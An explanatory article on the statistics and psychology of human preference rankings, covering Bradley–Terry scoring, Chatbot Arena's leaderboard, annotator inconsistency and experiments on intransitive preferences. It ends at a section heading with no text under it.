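# How reliable large human preference rankings are, and how the reasons behind them can be inferred

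## How human judgements become a ranking

A preference ranking orders alternatives by merit, based on people's choices. Researchers show people two or more alternatives, ask which they prefer, and combine thousands of their answers into one list or scoring rule. The alternatives may be handwriting samples, government policies or chatbot replies, and the people who judge them are called annotators. Psychologists have worked with such data since the 1920s, and statisticians and voting theorists have contributed their own mathematics. Artificial intelligence developers use it most today, because nobody has written a formula for a good answer but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

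Anyone who relies on such a ranking has to consider how far to trust it, which depends on whether the same people, or other people, would produce the same order again. They also have to consider what can be inferred from the order about why people chose as they did.

Annotators usually answer in one of three forms. In a pairwise comparison, they pick the better of two alternatives, sometimes with the option of a tie. In an ordered list, they arrange several alternatives from best to worst. In a rating, they give each alternative a number, say from 1 to 7. An ordered list of four alternatives compares six pairs at once, but it can't record a cycle, in which an annotator puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Ratings can't record one either, since numbers always have an order, so only separate pairwise comparisons can.

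### Reward models and leaderboards

In AI, preference judgements mostly serve one of two purposes. One is to train a reward model, which can give any response a score. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. The reward model also scores responses that no person has compared, so the annotators' choices affect far more text than they read.

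The other purpose is public comparison. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, a website that grew out of the multi-university collaboration LMSYS in 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and a vote cast with the names visible does not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the table, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes. By mid-2026 the total had passed 82 million, according to Arena's chief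 executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

The site's founders chose pairwise comparison because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena*, a large and changing crowd cannot easily share one grading standard, whereas anyone can pick the better of two answers. Later evidence from the same site supports this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters kept roughly the same view of which answer was better even as their standard for an acceptable answer rose.

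Arena's published table ranks language models, but its visitors only compare individual responses to prompts they wrote themselves. The ranking treats each comparison as one game between the two models that wrote the responses.

### Inconsistency, disagreement and intransitivity

In any large collection of human judgements, some answers conflict. These conflicts have different causes that call for different remedies, so treating them all as "noise" when building a ranking means applying the wrong remedy to some of them.

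Inconsistency means that one annotator answers the same question, or an equivalent one, differently on different occasions. For example, Maria reads two summaries of a news story on Monday and picks the first, then sees the same two on Thursday and picks the second. If such errors are random, the researcher can average them out by asking the question enough times. If Maria favours whichever summary appears on the left, asking again in the same layout repeats the error, so the researcher also has to swap the positions.

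Disagreement means that different annotators answer the same question differently. If Maria always prefers the short summary and Tomás always prefers the detailed one, neither has made a mistake. More votes from people like them would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Someone has to decide whose preferences the ranking should follow, or publish more than one ranking.

Intransitivity means preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Maria might consistently pick summary A over B because it is clearer, B over C because it is more accurate, and C over A because it is shorter. No ranking of the three summaries fits all her answers, so asking her again or choosing between annotators doesn't help. Representing her choices faithfully takes more than one number per summary. A group's majority preferences can also be intransitive, even if each member can rank the summaries consistently.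 If three people rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) identifies it with what statisticians call a circular triad, a set of three alternatives that beat one another in a ring.

Pooled votes often cannot show whether individual voters waver or firmly disagree with each other. A tally of 60 to 40 for A could equally come from a hundred wavering people who each lean slightly towards A, or from sixty who firmly prefer A and forty who firmly prefer B. To tell which, a researcher must ask the same person the same question more than once, and public leaderboards rarely do. Chiang and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, the average Arena user had cast fewer than three votes, on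 prompts they chose themselves.

### From votes to scores

Most AI rankings turn votes into an order with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each alternative one score. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. When the scores are equal, it is 50%. When A's score is higher by 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the gap. At 73% the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

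In practice, the analyst starts with the votes and looks for the scores that would make them most probable. If A won 73 of 100 contests with B, and B won 73 of 100 with C, the best-fitting gaps are both about 1. A's score is then about 2 above C's, and the method predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. A site can therefore rank a hundred or more models without comparing every pair, but its predictions for the untested pairs depend most heavily on the method's assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) remark in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the gaps unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score has meaning only relative to the others in its table.

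Reward models are trained with the same Bradley–Terry equation that leaderboards use, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A leaderboard estimates one score for each language model, while a reward model computes a score for each response from the text of the prompt and the response. A reward model can therefore score responses that were not in its training data.

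Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players who improve, but a fixed language model's rating should not depend on the order in which votes arrive. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. The site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and reweights the votes so that pairs of models do not gain influence merely because it showed them more often.

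The published scores still follow the chess scale, which the founders explained in their launch post, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap / 400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a win rate of about 76%, and one unit of the plain Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 points. The gaps at the top of the table are now much smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the standings for the first week of September 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first with 1507 ± 5 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead means a win rate of 50.3%. Kimi K3 Max, in twelfth place, had 1489 points, so the leader should beat it about 52.6% of the time, or roughly one more win in forty contests than if the two were evenly matched.

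The founders therefore proposed a more cautious ranking rule, described by Chiang and colleagues. A model drops one place only for each rival whose whole margin of error lies above its own. Several models can share first place, as the top two in September would.

Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, published in 1927, is an earlier model similar to Bradley–Terry. It assumes that the impression each alternative makes varies from moment to moment, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance that A wins is the probability that A's impression exceeds B's. For closely matched alternatives, the two models give such similar probabilities that few datasets could be used to distinguish them.

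Ordered lists need one more step, which the Plackett–Luce model supplies. It treats a list as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of everything, then the best of what remains, and so on down. For three alternatives with scores a, b and c,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. B then beats C with probability 73%, as in Bradley–Terry. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 49% for the order A-B-C. The reverse order, C-B-A, has a probability of just over 2%. Even with scores this far apart, we would expect about half of annotators to submit an order other than the "true" one.

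### What a single score assumes about cycles

People's choices between the same options can vary, so stochastic transitivity sets conditions on how often one option beats another, not on each individual choice. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. Win rates of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one.

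Bradley–Terry implies both conditions. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the gaps a − b and b − c are both at least zero. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Since a larger gap means a higher win rate, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. This is the strong condition, which implies the weak one.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity allows A to beat C at any rate from 73% upwards, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 88%. Data with no cycles can therefore still fit the model poorly, and the fitting procedure returns scores whether or not the fit is good.

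A cycle among a few votes also doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are intransitive. With the same scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a single vote on each pair, the three votes form a cycle by chance about 13% of the time.

### Comparing two rankings

Checking whether a second round of votes would give the same order requires a measure of how similar two rankings are, usually Kendall's tau. This is the number of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

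Suppose one group of annotators ranks four responses A-B-C-D and another ranks them A-C-D-B. The groups agree on four of the six pairs (AB, AC, AD and CD) and disagree on two (BC and BD), so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. If the second group had instead swapped only the top two responses (B-A-C-D) or only the bottom two (A-B-D-C), tau would have been (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Because tau weights every pair equally, two leaderboards can have a high tau but different winners.

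Even a tau of 1 does not show why the annotators ranked the responses as they did. If the longer responses in the set were also the more accurate ones, a group that rewarded accuracy and a group that rewarded length would produce the same ranking. Their rankings would differ only if they were also given a long response that was wrong.

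## Why one annotator answers the same question differently

In the few small studies that asked annotators the same question twice, between a tenth and a third of the answers changed. The effect on a ranking depends on why the answers changed, because some changes cancel out over many answers while others shift the result in one direction.

### What could change an answer

The simplest cause is a near-tie. If Maria finds two summaries about equally good, her mood or the sentence she happens to notice first can settle the choice. Suppose she picks summary A with probability p each time, and each choice is independent of the last. The chance that she answers the same way twice is

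p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator picks her favourite with probability p each time, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is 50% when p is 0.5, 68% when p is 0.8 and about 90% when p is 0.95. An annotator who repeats only 68% of her choices may therefore pick her favourite four times in five. Asking her many times would show how often she picks it, which measures how strongly she prefers it. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both assume this kind of variation.

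A lapse of attention, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, can change an answer even when one summary is plainly better. If the question were repeated, most answers would favour that summary and a few would not. Habitual skimming is harder to detect, because it can cause the same mistake every time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 people read as they chose between chatbot responses, by keeping the text blurred until they moved the mouse over it. The participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. If a summary's only serious error is in its last line, Maria could miss it on both Monday and Thursday and give the same answer each time.

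Some preferences form only when someone asks for them, and psychologists call these constructed preferences. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no finished ordering in mind and build a judgement from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. When Maria judges a chatbot's refusal to take sides on a controversial celebrity, she may think of fairness one day and evasiveness the next. She cares about both, so neither answer is a mistake. If asked repeatedly, she would move between the two answers, and reminding her of one consideration would change how often she gave each. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through using AI systems, so those systems help shape the feedback that developers later collect.

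Wording and order can also affect an answer. People choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive an operation than when told that 10% die. Repeating the exact question can't reveal this effect, just as it can't reveal a habit of favouring the left-hand response, so the researcher has to rephrase the question.

Finally, the annotator may have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same policy questions months apart. He concluded that they had answered without having a stable view, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. If Maria had no opinion about two responses, her choices would look random across repeated comparisons. They would also look random if she had weighed the responses carefully and found them exactly equal. Repetition alone cannot distinguish these cases, but separate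 "no opinion" and "equally good" buttons might.

### Repeat tests

The most direct test of whether people repeat their pairwise choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). The study examined whether people want chatbots to use stored personal information. Participants compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, where only one response used facts about them. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

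| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Annotators repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as we would expect if near-ties caused many of the changes, but the sample is too small to be sure of that difference. Even the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the real margin is wider because only ten people supplied all 75 comparisons. Some of the changes were also small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so consistency might be lower on ordinary pairs.

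They then trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, and described this as approaching the annotators' own consistency of 73.9%. But a model could score higher than that. If every pair were equally hard and nobody switched to a tie, annotators who repeat 73.9% of their choices would be picking the option they usually prefer about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted that option would score about 85%.

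Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, ran a repeat test of similarity judgements rather than preferences. Eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the left and right responses swapped. Across the 24 repeats, the annotators gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity (67%), 18 times for form (75%) and 19 times for meaning (79%). No rating changed by more than one point.

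The 68% for preferences and the 67% for overall similarity measure different things. In the similarity study, Qiu and colleagues required annotators to choose the same point on the scale, so a change from 3 to 4 counted as a miss. The preference study required only the same side of the scale, so each miss meant that someone had dropped or reversed a preference. The similarity study repeated questions after a dozen items, and the preference study after three days. People are more likely to remember their answer after the shorter delay, which favours consistency in the similarity study, although that study also swapped the responses, which makes its test stricter. Judging how similar two responses are is also a narrower task than choosing which you would rather receive, because the preference question leaves annotators to decide what counts.

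Annotators seem to change many of their answers because the items are hard. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences into categories, and each saw 62 sentences twice. They repeated 71% to 90% of their labels, and the changes clustered on sentences that fitted more than one category. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts again and changed their scores most where they had disagreed with each other the first time. Part of that pattern would appear even if the errors were random, because a large disagreement often includes one stray score that is unlikely to recur.

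People's general wishes for AI look steadier than their judgements of particular chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their description still fitted, though seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. The same people talked to four chatbots at a time, then rated and ranked them in the same sitting. The highest-rated chatbot came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time.

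### Ratings that may not reflect preferences

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the annotators' answers used to train chatbots do not reflect genuine preferences. Its evidence comes from two existing datasets of ratings rather than pairwise comparisons. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people rated chatbot responses using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Someone who means to give the same rating twice on scales like these can easily miss by a few points, so the ratings contain a kind of error that choices between two responses do not.

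Neither project deliberately repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental near-repeats. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. They kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the score changes within a person.

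By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures may overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical responses, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences between the texts. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of them differed in meaning. In one of those pairs, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details the school keeps. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator gave the higher harm rating to the prompt that the researchers considered worse.

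The PRISM rate is 54–55% under a wider definition of a pair used in an appendix, which gives almost 44,000 pairs at the same similarity cutoff. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to one prompt, so many of these pairs are probably scores for different answers, and those scores ought to differ.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the 44 by hand:

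- 25 were non-attitudes. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- 14 were constructed preferences. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54.
- 4 were measurement errors, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 was a real but unsettled view, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

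These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps and left out the people who answered consistently. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but they had already counted the lack of any plausible preference about a greeting as a reason for that label.

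Some of the 44 cases may have another explanation. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same short reply twice. Several of the published examples clearly come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to a thank-you. Some cases may therefore be two copies of one text rated on the same screen, rather than on separate occasions. Four of the examples also include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that some people barely moved the slider.

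The evidence on wording is clearer. One researcher judged that three of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs made the same request in different words. On those pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one about manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second prompt also mentioned maximising power output, so it may have sounded more like an engineering question. A follow-up survey of 15 people tested two pairs of prompts and found a significant wording effect on only one.

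### Do inconsistent answers lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms annotators were also more lenient on average, which should not happen if they were merely erratic. For each annotator and each topic, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings on that topic by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rated prompts on the same topic alike. The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average.

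The 13.19-point difference is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, though the abstract describes a shift of over 13 points from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

The ratio also compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who scores a mild request differently from a graphic one on the same topic gets a higher ratio than an annotator who scores both at 95. So lenient annotators may look less consistent partly because they draw more distinctions.

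To see whether this changes verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score exceeded 50. They report that filtering annotators by consistency flips 18.6% of the verdicts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, both compared with draws from everyone. Some verdicts would probably flip with any change of voters, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. The result shows that five-person majorities are fragile, but it is weaker evidence that inconsistency causes this.

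### Better models or better screening

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that an analyst can extend Bradley–Terry to account for these inconsistencies, by adding a term for each annotator's reliability or for questions that people find hard. But they argue that the causes need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information and should be dropped or given less weight, while a constructed preference contains some if the analyst knows how the question was asked. They add that ordinary noise models handle errors poorly when the errors tend in one direction.

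That last point is not decisive, because a model of ratings can include a term for how leniently each annotator rates. The argument about causes is stronger, because even a sophisticated model can't distinguish annotators who waver from annotators who firmly disagree with each other unless the same annotator answers some questions more than once.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that screening out careless annotators would not remove the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so there was no obvious group to exclude. In the similarity study by Qiu and colleagues, annotators gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, yet a third of their overall ratings changed on repeat. Such checks catch people who aren't reading at all but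 would miss someone who skips the last paragraph.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which should be enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to reliably distinguish a person who is 70% consistent from one who is 80% consistent. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting answers based on these repeats produces a better reward model.

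### What averaging removes

Averaging ratings works well when their errors are independent. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so if a single rating typically misses by 20 points, the average of four misses by about 10 and the average of 100 by about 2. Majority votes also become more accurate as voters are added. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better response, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

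Adding more annotators does not reduce a bias they share. Two of the PluriHarms pairs show how such a bias differs from random variation. When annotators rated two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of them changed their score by more than 30 points, but they moved in both directions and the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, 24% moved by more than 30 points, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a 15-point gap that more annotators would measure more precisely but not close.

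Non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion, can shrink a response's lead or change the ranking. Suppose 70% of voters favour response A by four to one and the other 30% choose at random. A's win rate falls from 80% to 71%, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale falls from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still wins. If the voters without an opinion tend to click the same side of the screen, they can also change the order.

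Asking more people averages out habits that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share. Researchers can keep some shared biases from favoring any one alternative by randomizing the layout or wording. In the PRISM-X experiment, whichever chatbot was on the far right came first 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so each chatbot had the same chance of getting that advantage.

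## When one person's preferences really are intransitive

If an annotator follows a rule that makes her prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, more answers from her would only confirm the cycle. Such rules are easy to construct, and some look sensible. Showing that a real person follows one is much harder, because someone who switches between several consistent rankings can produce the same votes.

### Rules that lead in a circle

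Suppose Maria is comparing three pairs of headphones, two at a time. A has a quality of 1 and a price of 1, B has 2 and 2, and C has 3 and 3. She takes the cheaper pair unless the quality differs by 2 or more, in which case she takes the better one. She therefore always picks A over B and B over C, because each is cheaper and only slightly worse, but she always picks C over A, because the quality gap is 2.

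Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because one attribute takes priority over another, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary, and a semiorder because small differences count as ties. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. When two candidates' IQ scores differ by less than 3 points, the employer hires the more experienced one.

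A majority vote among criteria can also produce a cycle. Suppose three chatbot responses rank A-B-C for clarity, B-C-A for accuracy and C-A-B for brevity, and Maria prefers whichever response is better on more criteria. She prefers A to B for clarity and brevity, B to C for clarity and accuracy, and C to A for accuracy and brevity. This is a Condorcet cycle with one person's three criteria in place of three voters.

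The semiorder ignores small gaps and the majority vote ignores the size of gaps, but a person who takes all of this information into account can still have intransitive preferences. Suppose Maria gives one point to a quality gap of 1, four points to a quality gap of 2, and 1.5 points to each unit of price. A and B differ by one unit in both quality and price, as do B and C, so price outweighs quality by 1.5 points to 1 in each comparison. A and C differ by two units in both, so quality outweighs price by 4 points to 3.

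Tversky analyzed choices made by comparing alternatives one attribute at a time and adding up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, such choices are sure to be transitive only if each attribute's contribution is proportional to the perceived gap. Each alternative could then be given its own total score, and choosing the higher score cannot produce a cycle. Methods that fit one fixed weight to each criterion therefore cannot reproduce any of Maria's cycles. Psychologists still debate whether people whose preferences form cycles are ignoring small gaps or weighing everything. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares these two kinds of account.

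### Experiments built to produce cycles

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. From best to worst, the partners ranked A-B-C on intelligence, B-C-A on looks and C-A-B on wealth. Seventeen students (27%) chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and nobody made the reverse three choices. May attributed this to these students picking whoever was better on two of the three traits.

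Purely random answers would have produced cycles in both directions, but ordinary mistakes can favour one direction. Each student judged each pair only once, so a student whose real order was A-B-C needed only one mistake, on A against C, to produce the cycle that May observed. The reverse cycle would have taken two mistakes. A-B-C was also the most common order, with 21 students.

Tversky collected many more answers from each person. He made five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He put each gamble on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing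 neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing gambles at opposite ends of the range.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose early answers suggested intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each judged all ten pairs of five gambles, a to e, 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make the repeats harder to remember. The majority choices of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. By Tversky's test, the violations were statistically significant for five students.

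The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test, and 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he widened the gaps in probability, and only eight did when he narrowed the gaps in prize money.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants by their early answers, keeping 15 of 36, and adjusted the gaps between applicants' scores to match the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples formed cycles. He calculated that noisy but transitive preferences would produce cycles in about 20% of triples, and the semiorder in 30%.

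None of these 15 students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. On seeing the record, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but later called the semiorder "a reasonable way to make choices".

Tversky wanted to see whether he could produce reliable cycles, and he chose both the alternatives and the people to make cycles likely, so his results do not show how common such preferences are. In later tests with gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

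### Moving between consistent orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even a reliable majority cycle need not mean that anyone has intransitive preferences. Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two meeting places. On Mondays she teaches near A, and the places rank A-B-C from closest to farthest. On Wednesdays they rank B-C-A, and on Fridays C-A-B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, yet on any given day she could rank all three places.

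An annotator could do the same by caring most about accuracy in one session and brevity in another. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which asks whether any mixture of consistent orders could have produced the choices. A single order can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However often someone switches between orders, the rates must therefore satisfy

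P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The professor's rates add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies it. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% violates it, because their rates add up to 2.1. They still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since they choose A over C 70% of the time. With five or fewer alternatives, a person's choice rates can come from a mixture of strict orders exactly when every triple stays within this limit in both directions.

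Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's gambles and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Tversky's student with the 15% rate chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. With 20 answers per pair, sampling error could easily explain this excess. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limits somewhere, but only one significantly. Of 107 data sets that pooled answers from different people, including May's, 12 exceeded the limits. Four of those did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

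Tversky's significance test was also faulty. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that it used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out mixtures of orders.

They also repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 repeats of each pair. Two of the 54 data sets broke the limits significantly, which is no more than we would expect from false alarms, but both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If the tests were independent, the chance of any of the 18 students producing two such false alarms would be under 1%. That student may well have had intransitive preferences, or at least preferences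 that no mixture of strict orders could describe.

The test can detect large violations. In simulations with 20 answers per pair, it rejected about 77% of 1,000 random patterns from outside the limits. It would miss smaller violations more often, and there are two other reasons to interpret its results cautiously.

A data set can pass the test even if most people in it have intransitive preferences. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a group in which a third cycle one way, a third cycle the other way, and a third have the order A-B-C. A over B, B over C and A over C each get two-thirds of the choices, so the group passes easily. Something similar happens with May's students, whose choices along the cycle were 39, 57 and 33 out of 62, a total of 2.08. The 17 students who cycled raised the total, but 12 students with consistent orders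 lowered it because they made only one of the three choices along the cycle.

A person with transitive preferences can also fail the test. Suppose Tomás always prefers A to B to C, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. His total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. The test assumes that every answer follows the order Tomás holds at that moment, so it doesn't allow for mistakes. It also doesn't allow for ties, although researchers often force people to choose between options they like equally.

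### Asking every question twice

Birnbaum asks each person every question at least twice and uses the changed answers to estimate how often people make mistakes. His true-and-error model assumes that each person has one underlying pattern of preferences, which may be a cycle, and that each question has its own error rate.

Asking the same questions in two rounds helps distinguish a real cycle from one caused by mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, someone who ranks A first, B second and C third would show the A-B-C-A cycle in both rounds less than 1% of the time, while someone who really has that cycle would show it in both about 53% of the time.

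Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, in which 100 people judged 11 sets of three gambles in two rounds. In one set, X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. In the first round, 59 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and nobody cycled in the opposite direction. The rates of these three preferences add up to 2.37, far above the limit for a mixture of strict orders.

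Twenty-six people repeated the cycle in the second round, and the model estimated that it was the true preference of 51% of participants. But the model fitted this set poorly. It assumes that preferences stay the same between rounds, and ranking the three gambles in between may have changed how participants saw them. In the second round, only 39 people showed the original cycle, while 18 showed the opposite one.

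Two other sets fitted the model better, and Birnbaum estimated that 34% and 38% of participants had a real cycle in them. Across all 11 sets, the estimates for cycles in that direction averaged 18%. Butler and Pogrebna had designed the gambles to test a theory that people choose whichever option is more likely to give the higher payoff. That theory predicts cycles in the opposite direction, so the experiment is evidence for intransitive preferences but not for the theory.

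### What response times add

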